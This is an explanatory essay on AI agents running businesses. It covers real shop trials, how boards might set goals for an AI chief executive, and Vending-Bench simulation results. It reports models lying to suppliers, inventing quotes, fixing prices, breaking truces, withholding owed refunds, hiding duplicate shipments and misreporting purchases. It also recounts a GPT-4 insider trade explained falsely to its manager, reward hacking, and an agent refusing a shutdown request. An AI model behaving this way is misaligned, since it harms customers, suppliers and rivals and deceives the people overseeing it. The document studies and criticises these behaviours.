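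The agents also tended to keep talking when they should have stopped. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged so many messages planning it that they used up the credit he had bought to run them. He got more useful work from them once he limited how often each could speak in a meeting, and the company eventually produced a working prototype. Claudius and Seymour's overnight conversations were a similar failure, and in both cases people reduced the problem by imposing firmer rules.

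False reports were still a problem in 2026. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs let about 25 *Fortune* journalists use an agent called Vendo to get supplies for attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, according to Lichtenberg. It ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said such agents do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once, which is a serious limitation in a chief executive.

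A director who reads only an AI manager's summaries cannot catch this kind of error. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as bank statements, delivery notes or a call to a customer. Directors have always needed such evidence with human managers too, but a human who invents user tests knows that getting caught could end his career.

### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

In July 2026 Skyfall AI set out a plan to buy a software company and install an AI as its chief executive. It is unclear whether Skyfall has bought one. The plan would make a better experiment than a new gift shop because investors could compare the AI's results with years of accounts from when humans ran the company. They would still have to allow for anything else the new owner changed, such as prices or the size of the workforce.

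Petersson has suggested a safer test in which a large company builds a "shadow copy" of itself and lets an AI run the copy alongside the real business. This would reveal many bad decisions before they did any harm. It would be less useful for judging good decisions, because no real customers would see the AI's prices or employees receive its orders.

### Which failures better models may remove

Forgetting is the most promising candidate for a fix. Claudius went back to discounts it had abolished, and Luna lost both a rota and an attendance policy. A shop can keep its discount decisions, rotas and policies in an ordinary database and have software check them every morning. Giving Claudius constant access to its purchase costs was a fix of this kind. Newer models may also be better at looking things up. Nobody has published a comparison of Luna's performance before and after its move to Fable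 5.2, which would help show how much the model itself matters.

Deception is less likely to go away, because anyone who controls money attracts people who want it. Shoppers at Andon Market regularly try to bargain with Luna, and human finance departments also receive forged instructions from criminals. Agents can get better at resisting deception, though. One of the *Fortune* journalists used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper telling Vendo to treat a request as official, and Vendo refused. This looks like progress since the newsroom trial, although the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have refused because of those requests without recognising that the letter was fake.

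Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Refusing was correct if the journalist had no authority to give the order, since otherwise any customer could shut the business down, but refusing the same request from the owner would be alarming. As with the forged board document, the agent needs a reliable way to know who is speaking, which intelligence alone does not provide.

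Authority over staff creates problems that better memory will not solve. With perfect records, Luna would have known that the employee was late 17 times, but not whether he was caring for a sick parent or whether his colleagues minded. Somebody had to ask him. Somebody also had to tell him the decision and take legal responsibility for it, and at Andon Market people did both. Their review also protected the employee if Luna had got the facts wrong. An ordinary company that adopted an AI manager to save money on human managers would have a strong incentive to cut that review.

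The sale of the two mugs failed because Luna was offline and only Luna had the authority to take payment. A more reliable model would be offline less often, but Andon Labs could have solved most of the problem by letting the employee in the shop take cash.

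## What an AI manager should be told to aim for

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The instruction didn't specify when the profit was due, how much of the money Luna could risk, or whether a profit would count if it came from underpaying the staff. Such a brief instruction can work for a gift shop because its founders can step in the same day. An AI running a company with thousands of employees would need a more detailed one, and economists and lawyers have argued for decades about what a company's goal should be.

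### Why a company's goal is harder to state than a task's

"Deliver every order by Friday at the lowest cost" is a workable goal for a program that schedules lorries. It can be short because other people in the company have already decided which customers to serve, how long drivers should rest, and that saving an hour doesn't justify another lorry. If a hospital places a late order for tonight, which the goal doesn't cover, the dispatcher can ask her manager.

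An AI chief executive would report only to the board, and everyone else would bring such questions to it. Its goal has to specify what the scheduler's goal could leave unstated: whose interests count, over how many years, how much risk is acceptable, and which laws and customs it must follow even when doing so costs money.

An AI manager pursuing a goal that looks sensible can still ruin a company by taking too much risk. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of doubling the company's value and a 40% chance of wiping it out. On average it raises the value by 20%, so an AI told to maximise expected value would accept it, and would accept the next one too. The company's chance of surviving five such bets in a row is about 8%. Those odds might suit investors who have limited liability and many other shares, but not the company's staff.

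A chief executive also controls many of the figures that measure success. An AI told to maximise cash on 31 December can hold back €3 million of supplier payments until January, which raises the year-end balance without making the company richer. A scheduling program has less control over how its success is measured, because customers know when their goods arrived even if the program misreports deliveries.

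Computer scientists have met this problem in much simpler settings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to score well by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Anyone watching could see the boat going round in circles, but a similar failure in a company could go unnoticed for years because the company would look healthy while it met its targets.

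### A maintenance budget

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and is considering a cut in maintenance. The cut would save €10 million a year for three years. In year five, worn-out equipment would fail and cost €60 million to put right. Whether the AI should make the cut depends on how the board worded its goal:

| Goal | Value of the cut | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of year three | +€30 million | Cut |
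| Total cash over five years | −€30 million | Keep maintaining |
| Present value at 8% a year | −€15 million | Keep maintaining |
| Present value at 30% a year | +€2 million | Cut |

Present value converts future money into today's money, on the principle that a euro now is worth more than a euro later. With a yearly discount rate *r*, and amounts in millions of euros, the calculation is:

value of the cut = 10/(1+r) + 10/(1+r)² + 10/(1+r)³ − 60/(1+r)⁵

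At a discount rate of 8%, the savings are worth €25.8 million today and the failure costs €40.8 million. At 30%, the savings are worth €18.2 million and the failure costs €16.2 million, because the failure comes later and is discounted more. The savings outweigh the cost of the failure once the rate rises above about 25%.

The right rate depends on what else the owners could do with the money and how long they are willing to wait, so data about the plant can't determine it. A pension fund might accept 8%, while an investor in risky start-ups might want 30%. If the board doesn't set the rate, the AI has to choose one, and that choice will determine its answer.

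A goal of having the most cash at the end of year three resembles goals already in use. CEO-Bench scores its simulated managers on their cash after 500 days, and many executives' bonus plans cover about three years. A human manager with such a bonus might still maintain the equipment because she expects to be there in year five or because she knows the people who work beside it, but an AI that took its goal literally would have neither reason.

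Even with a fixed discount rate, whether the cut is profitable depends on estimates of the failure's cost and probability. At 8%, the cut becomes profitable if the failure costs less than about €38 million, or if the chance of a €60 million failure is below about 63%. The AI would probably produce both estimates itself. A board that wanted its goal to constrain the AI's decisions would have to get them from someone else, such as an outside engineer.

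### Maximising what shareholders' shares are worth

In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer to what a company is for. He argued that executives should run a business as its owners wish (quoted in Hart and Zingales, 2017, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*). He thought most owners want as much profit as possible within society's basic rules, including both law and "ethical custom".

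Making money is the easier of the two aims to give an AI. A listed company's share price reflects investors' estimates of its future profits, so it would fall today if they knew about the maintenance cut. This gives an AI told to raise the share price a reason to protect profits in year five, even if its own results are due in year three. But investors can't inspect the valves. They rely on what the company publishes, and an AI chief executive would write much of that. The AI could keep up the maintenance, or it could make the cut and leave it out of the annual report. Unlisted companies also have no market share price to use as a target.

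The other half, ethical custom, is harder. Hart and Zingales point out that Friedman did not elaborate on it, though a human executive hardly needs him to. People often drop these words when they repeat the formula, and for human managers that may do little harm. But if a machine took its instructions literally, these words would provide much of the constraint on its behavior.

### Maximising what shareholders want

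Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that companies should serve their shareholders, but they deny that shareholders want only money. Some people pay more for fair trade coffee or an electric car. If someone would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution, she might want a company she owns shares in to do the same.

Friedman's reply was that the company should make the money and shareholders could spend it on good causes if they wished. Hart and Zingales think he was right about charity, because a donation does the same good whether the company or a shareholder makes it, so each shareholder may as well decide for herself. They think he was wrong when the profit and the harm come from the same act and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who gave their profit from those sales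 to gun-control campaigns might achieve less than the company could by not selling the magazines.

Their model turns this into a rule. Each shareholder gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to harm that the company does to other people. She prefers the clean option to the dirty one if:

λ > (profit from the dirty option − profit from the clean option) / harm from the dirty option

Suppose the chemical plant's owners would pay only €20 million of the €60 million, and farmers downstream would bear the other €40 million with no way to recover it. At 8%, the maintenance cut is now worth about €12.2 million to the company and does about €27.2 million of harm to the farmers, so the company gains about 45 cents for each euro of harm. A shareholder who minds a euro of harm to strangers at least as much as losing 45 cents of her own would vote to keep up the maintenance. If the shareholders could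 protect the farmers themselves for €10 million, Friedman's answer would be better, because they could take the profit, pay for the protection and still keep about €2.2 million.

An AI told to aim for shareholder welfare therefore needs a measure of it other than the share price. Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on company policies, and an AI could make this much cheaper by polling thousands of them before a big decision. However, the AI would also write the question, and shareholders would vote differently if asked "Should we save €30 million on maintenance?" than if asked "Should we risk flooding the farms with solvent?"

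Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for the decision. In their model, an investor who would vote against a dirty technology will happily hold shares in a company that uses it if she had no part in the choice. If shareholders hand all such choices to an AI, they may not feel responsible for any of them, and the company will then act as if every λ were zero even though most of its owners care. The remedy would be to ask shareholders first and write their answer into the AI's goal as policy.

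Some shareholders appear willing to pay for environmental and social goals. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, note a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on these issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value. But pressure from some shareholders doesn't establish λ for the rest, and a vote would be better evidence.

### Balancing everyone's interests

Many people think a company should also serve its employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours for their own sake. There is an economic case for this as well as a moral one. A job might require an engineer to move her family to a remote town and spend two years learning equipment that no other employer uses. Her contract can't protect her against every way the company could later take advantage of that commitment. If she expects the company to dismiss her as soon as that becomes profitable, she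 may not take the job, and the company will be worse off too.

Michael Jensen, who developed the theory of agency costs with William Meckling, argued in 2001 that nobody can maximise several things at once without knowing how much of one to give up for another. Managers with several goals and no weights can defend almost any decision, so nobody can hold them to account. Jensen wanted companies to maximise long-run market value and to look after employees and customers as a means to that end.

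His objection applies more strongly to an AI. If an AI told to balance the interests of the staff, the town and the shareholders keeps open the plant that loses £4 million a year and employs 300 people, and does so for the sake of the jobs, it has valued each job at more than £13,000 a year. Nobody wrote that weight down. It came from the model's training, and it might change when the supplier replaces the model. Directors also have unstated weights, but they can argue about them with each other, and shareholders can vote the directors out.

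A board could set limits instead of weights. It might forbid any closure that cuts more than 200 jobs and tell the AI to maximise value otherwise. The AI would then ignore the harm of up to 200 redundancies but reject a closure with 201, however much value it created. Nobody on the board values jobs that way.

Jensen was right that a manager needs trade-offs, but his alternative, long-run market value, involves them too. It gives the farmers downstream a weight of zero unless hurting them eventually costs the company money. It also needs a discount rate and a figure that nobody can observe until the long run is over. Its advantage is that people can check it more easily. A company that promises returns to shareholders will find it harder to explain away a bad decade than one that promises to serve everybody.

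### Rewarding only what people can measure

Whichever purpose a board chooses, it will be tempted to give the AI only the part the board can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can make things worse. The paper is about human workers, but one of its examples, an employee who both produces goods and looks after the equipment, is close to the chemical plant. The employer can count the goods but can't easily tell how much the equipment has deteriorated.

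In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. The employee divides her effort between the two jobs. A bigger bonus makes her work harder on output, but some of that effort comes out of maintenance. If we leave aside her dislike of risk, the best bonus is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on output, B₂ is the value of one more unit on maintenance, and s is how much maintenance effort she drops for each extra unit she puts into output. Suppose B₁ is €100, B₂ is €160 and s is ½. The best bonus is then €100 − ½ × €160, or €20, although the extra output is worth €100. If B₂ were €200, the best bonus would be zero.

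If an employee can switch effort freely between two jobs, even a tiny bonus for output in one will lead them to put all their effort into that job. An employer who needs both jobs done should pay a fixed salary, even if they can measure that output accurately. This works because most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it, so they will follow instructions.

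The theory fits some familiar arrangements, such as fast-food franchising. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that franchisees paid at most 10% of sales to the parent company and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically got no bonus. A franchisee owns the kitchen she would wear out for a good year's sales, whereas a salaried manager given the same incentive would be damaging the chain's property.

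An AI doesn't get tired or need a bonus, so the argument about effort doesn't carry over directly. But it still has to divide a limited budget between maintenance and output. A single score, such as year-three cash, acts like an enormous bonus for output and none for maintenance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward a measurable result only weakly, or not at all, to protect something they can't measure. They suggest that a self-driving car might need only a weak reward for speed if its designers also want it to be considerate to other drivers.

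A company might do the equivalent of paying a plain salary by giving the AI a written plan to carry out and no score to maximise. The board would lose some of the push for results that made it want an AI manager. It would also be relying on the model to carry out the plan faithfully without a score, and a company buying a model has no simple way to check that it will.

Another option is to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer does better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The board could let the AI run production for profit and give an engineer a maintenance budget that the AI can't change. But the AI could still damage the equipment by running the machines too hot. Splitting a chief executive's job is harder still, since it consists largely of deciding between things like output and maintenance.

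### Goals as unfinished contracts

No board can write down everything it wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and an economist of law, compare an AI's objective to a contract, because lawyers have long accepted that contracts are almost always incomplete. For example, a contract might say only that a seller will deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, but neither side means it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

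Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives are incomplete for the same reasons contracts are. People who write contracts and people who design objectives both fail to foresee some events, and they lack the time and money to spell out every case. Contracts can't rely on terms a court can't verify, just as objectives can't include things engineers don't know how to teach a machine. Both groups may also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather revise the terms than guess. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a faulty objective is the normal case and not a designer's blunder.

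Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them. Suppose someone hires a removal worker and pays her for each box she carries across a room. If there is a vase in her path, she walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot rewarded only for boxes would knock it over. She knows that if she broke it, the owner would object, a court might make her pay for it, and she would feel foolish. She also knows that if the boxes hold equipment for a surgeon with a dying patient, delivering them matters more than the vase. A robot following a general instruction to disturb as little as possible would get that case wrong.

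A board that tells a human chief executive to raise profits leaves many limits unstated, such as that she mustn't read the staff's medical records or let the company's only fire engine rust. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving an AI a fixed list of such norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community expects, much as a removal worker knows to walk around a vase without being told.

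The comparison is weak in one respect, since the worker consults these norms partly because other people enforce them. She can lose her job, her reputation or a lawsuit if she ignores them. An AI manager could understand the norm about vases perfectly and have nothing to lose by ignoring it, so only its training can make it behave like her.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a solution that economists call selling the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the company gains or loses from everything that affects it, including things that nobody thought to put in her contract. Similarly, the reward for an AI that tags photographs for a social network could include the network's size, advertising income and bad publicity. They mention the Google software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all such measures. For an AI that runs the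 whole company, though, this reward would again amount to market value. It would count harm only when it affects the company's accounts, as it can when customers notice something offensive.

### Goal-setting as the main question of company law

In their ECGI paper on self-driving corporations, John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller argued that once algorithms run companies, setting the algorithms' goals will replace the principal-agent problem as the central question of corporate governance. Much of company law exists because managers have interests of their own. Armour and Eidenmüller wrote that an algorithm has none, acts in neither good nor bad faith, and pursues its goal with great precision.

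German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests, a vague standard that gives human managers useful discretion. Armour and Eidenmüller expected that someone would have to specify for an algorithm how much the share price should count, over what period, which other goals matter and how to measure them, how to settle conflicts, and what limits to observe. They thought this would be easier in countries where companies aim mainly at shareholder value. They also doubted that legislators would, or should, allow algorithms as much discretion as human directors have. For example, people might not accept a self-driving company that ran a nuclear power station mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

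They proposed a "corridor" of permitted goals. The founders would have to declare that the company's goal lay within it, and the state would dissolve any company whose goal later moved outside it. They did not want officials to approve each company on its merits, because that would create uncertainty and discourage risky but worthwhile businesses.

In the United States this would be a large change. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, argues that American law mostly leaves a company's objectives to the people who create it. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies already moves slightly in the other direction by confining the AI manager to a stated purpose. But a purpose such as "wholesale trade in steel" restricts the company's line of business without limiting how hard it may press its suppliers.

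The main weakness of Armour and Eidenmüller's 2020 account is its assumption that algorithms optimise whatever goal they receive. The language models that have run shops since then pursued their goals much less consistently. Claudius was instructed to make a profit but kept handing out discounts because customers asked nicely. Training leaves such a model with habits its owner didn't choose, which are something like interests of its own. The owner therefore still has a principal-agent problem, in addition to the problem of choosing a goal. A regulator who checks the declared goal may also learn little about what the company will do.

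### Law as a limit or as a price

Nearly every proposed goal ends with the words "within the law", which can mean either that the AI must obey the law or that it must only account for the penalties for breaking it. Suppose a safety regulation requires the plant's maintenance, the fine for skipping it is €5 million, and inspectors catch one offender in five. An AI that only accounts for penalties would subtract an expected fine of €1 million from its savings, and with a discount rate of 30% it would still gain from the cut. An AI that must obey the law would never consider the cut, whatever the fine.

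O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call the first kind an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its owner and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the owner more harm than good. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit has the same attitude. They trace the idea to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that to understand the law, one should look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences for himself. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to.

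Company law already bars human directors from having the company break the law for profit. Delaware's courts hold that a director who deliberately does so breaches her duty of good faith, and the state grants charters only for lawful purposes. A board that told its AI to decide whether to obey the law by weighing fines against savings would be asking it to do something the directors may not do themselves.

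Some owners would still want AI henchmen. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a built-in refusal to break the law makes an owner's goals harder to achieve. An AI henchman also wouldn't bargain with prosecutors to save itself, and it could hide an offence from its managers so that they could honestly deny knowing about it. A careful board might lose business to a less scrupulous rival, which is an argument for making the refusal compulsory for all companies.

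Treating every law as an absolute limit would be too strict, however. A company that breaks a supply contract and pays damages has usually done what courts expect, and delivery firms routinely accept parking fines. Some rules are also unclear, and a company that avoided every tax position with a 10% chance of being wrong would pay far more tax than its competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They don't ask AI agents to obey every law perfectly, they are open to letting them run some legal risk, and they are most confident in their case for AI that exercises government power. Somebody at a company therefore has to decide which laws an AI may never break and which it may treat as a cost. Laws that protect people's lives belong in the first group, and the board should probably put them there before the AI has a reason to argue otherwise.

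An AI also has to know the law to follow it. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign an onion contract that neither knew was illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues are optimistic that AIs can meet this requirement, because current models can read statutes, track changes in them and consult a lawyer when a case is hard. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the proposal is technically feasible and has a sound legal basis. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to present a consensus.

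### Whether language models can fill the gaps themselves

An obvious objection is that the robot in the vase story is out of date. It was rewarded for moving boxes and didn't know what a vase was. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including novels, court judgments and employees' complaints about their managers, so nobody needs to tell it that vases are fragile or that staff expect privacy. If it can infer such things as well as a new chief executive does, a board could give it an ordinary, incomplete instruction and expect the model to interpret it sensibly.

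Luna inferred a standard it hadn't been given when it turned down applicants without retail experience, since its instruction to make a profit didn't mention one. But it also left the fact that it was an AI out of the job advertisement. It knew applicants would care, and gave more weight to filling the jobs. Inferring a norm is a different ability from keeping to it when that costs money, and an AI manager needs both. Direct experiments are needed to show how models behave under strong pressure to make a profit.

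A good test would measure separately whether a model can infer a norm and whether the norm guides its decisions. Researchers could put a model in charge of a simulated chemical plant and tell it to maximise cash at the end of year three, without mentioning maintenance, neighbours or safety. Before the simulation, they could ask it what a responsible manager would do about the worn equipment. They could then raise the savings from neglect in steps, from €1 million to €50 million a year, and record when the model stopped maintaining the plant. A model that described the norm correctly but stopped maintaining the plant at €2 million would have inferred the norm without being guided by it.

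The test should vary the wording of the goal too. If a model keeps up the maintenance when told to "run the plant well" but not when told to "maximise cash", its good behaviour depends on wording that a busy board might choose without thinking. The test should also include cases in which a sensible manager would break the usual rule, such as postponing repairs for a month to pay wages during a banking crisis. Otherwise a model that always followed the rule out of excessive caution would get full marks.

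Experienced human managers should decide the same cases as the model, under the same instructions. If nine out of ten agree, their answer is a fair standard for the model. If they split evenly, as directors often do over closing a plant, the model has no shared norm to infer, so the board will have to decide and put its decision in the instructions.

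## How AI managers behave when told to maximise profit

Andon Labs spent much of 2026 putting AI models in charge of simulated vending machines, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Several leading models lied to suppliers, fixed prices with rivals and refused to refund customers without being told to do so. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the highest average profit.

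An earlier experiment had shown that a model might break the law under commercial pressure. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional firm that was doing badly. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it in about three-quarters of the runs, although its managers had made clear that they disapproved of insider trading. It then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The test was short and offered one large temptation, whereas a manager who runs a business for a year meets many smaller ones.

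### A year in charge of a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

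Andon Labs added problems that it had encountered with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after the model has agreed to it. Honest suppliers may deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Under the instructions, the model's performance is measured only by its bank balance at the end of the year. A refund therefore lowers the score, and the only reason to pay one is that the customer is owed the money.

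In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score.

The first version of the test mostly measured whether a model could keep going. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. By 2026 the best models could reliably finish the year with a profit, so researchers could study how they earned it.

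### Misconduct from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year in February 2026 with about $8,017 on average, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed to pay and then didn't, because "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. The website Claude World reports that it also told a supplier it was buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively" from them, while it was buying from others too, and that the supplier cut its prices by 40%.

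In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement, and bottled water rose to $3. When a rival ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. Charging more when a competitor has sold out is ordinary business, and much less serious than promising a refund and keeping the money, though press reports list the Kit Kat increase alongside the model's other conduct.

Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies to suppliers and no attempts to gain power over rivals, although the model still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors had. Honesty alone probably does not explain the lower earnings, because most of the faults that Andon Labs lists are unrelated to it. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership"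 in one run. It also often left the vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

Opus 4.8 was worse at negotiating prices than Opus 4.7, possibly in part because it was more honest. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but it also deceived suppliers, so some of its savings may have come from lying.

Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well were not very reassuring. When it turned down collusion in one case, it wrote that the plan was risky and probably against the rules, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Before Opus 4.8 joined a price agreement in another case, it considered whether another agent might report it and decided that the simulation's rules allowed the deal. It raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8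 looks closer to the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, which obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too serious, so its behaviour depends on how closely it expects its supervisors to check.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a partial step backwards. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did.

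Andon Labs acknowledged that five games are too few to say much about a model's general tendencies. In a larger set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent rivals about six times as many emails, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but it tried to coordinate in a share of its emails more than double that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is probably more inclined to collude, but this evidence alone isn't enough for a board to choose between the two models.

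### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) described it as the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that best behaves as its developers intend. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic said the model deceived people less often than its other recent models. Within days, Andon Labs' Arena results cast doubt on that claim.

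Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which model was behind each human pseudonym. They could write to "management", which sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened.

Three AI managers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, one of them, Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

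A one-cent price difference matters in the Arena because customers almost always choose the cheapest drink. Suppose 60 people a day want one. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 20 bottles and makes $13 in profit. If Sol alone drops to $2.14, it sells all 60 and makes $38.40. The gain from undercutting is also why price-fixing agreements among human-run companies often collapse, and why cartel members spend so much effort watching each other.

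Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. According to a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), Opus 5 then sent Sol an angry email but promised not to report it, because it considered the trick competitive and not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

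Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the machines.

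The press has often confused results from the solo test with results from the Arena, where models compete. Opus 5's average of $11,182, a record at the time, came from the solo test, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic both reported it as the competition result. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

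Opus 5 had nobody to fix prices or break truces with when it set its solo record, so that misconduct can't explain the result. The record also wasn't clear, because it beat Opus 4.7's average by only $245, and the leaderboard gives Opus 5's figure a margin of about $2,100 either way.

Anthropic's claim about deception may still be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people across a wide range of conversations can do so often when negotiating over money. A company that wants an AI to run its purchasing should give more weight to how the model behaves in negotiations.

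### What refusing refunds was worth

Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. TechRepublic reports that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

Andon Labs estimated that refusing refunds gained at most about $424 a run, or roughly 6% of Opus 5's final balance in the Arena. Without that money, Opus 5 would still have finished second, with about $6,600, more than twice Kimi K3's balance, so cheating its customers did not change its place.

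An AI manager looking for extra profit had much more to gain from buying and pricing well than from keeping $3.50 that it owed somebody. On its *Vending-Bench 2* page, the research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the solo test, some $47,000 more than the best AI result.

Refusing refunds would also be riskier in a real business. Customers who paid by card can ask their bank to reverse the charge, and those who get no refund may tell colleagues to avoid the machine or complain to the building's owner. The $424 is therefore a better estimate of what refusing refunds was worth in the simulation than of what a company would gain by it.

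Lying to suppliers may have been worth more than refusing refunds. If a machine sells 5,000 drinks a year and a false quote cuts the cost of each by 35 cents, the lie saves $1,750, about four times the most that Opus 5 could have gained from refusing refunds. But the simulated suppliers may be easier to fool than real ones, and Chen and colleagues ran CEO-Bench on fixed rules because of this weakness. A real wholesaler who hears of a quote well below everyone else's might ask to see it.

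### Whether the models that lied earned more

In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them fixed prices, but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see as it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one lie, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

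xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. An agent consults its notes for months, so a policy like that can turn one dishonest decision into a habit. It also leaves written evidence, which a company could find if anyone read the notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

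Andon Labs' solo results show no clear link between lying to suppliers and profit:

| Model | Average final balance, solo test | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
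| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied average about $10,700, and the three that didn't average about $10,900. This is good evidence that a model can earn a lot without lying to its suppliers, but weak evidence that lying doesn't increase earnings, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty, and all three honest ones come from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra might have earned more if it had lied.

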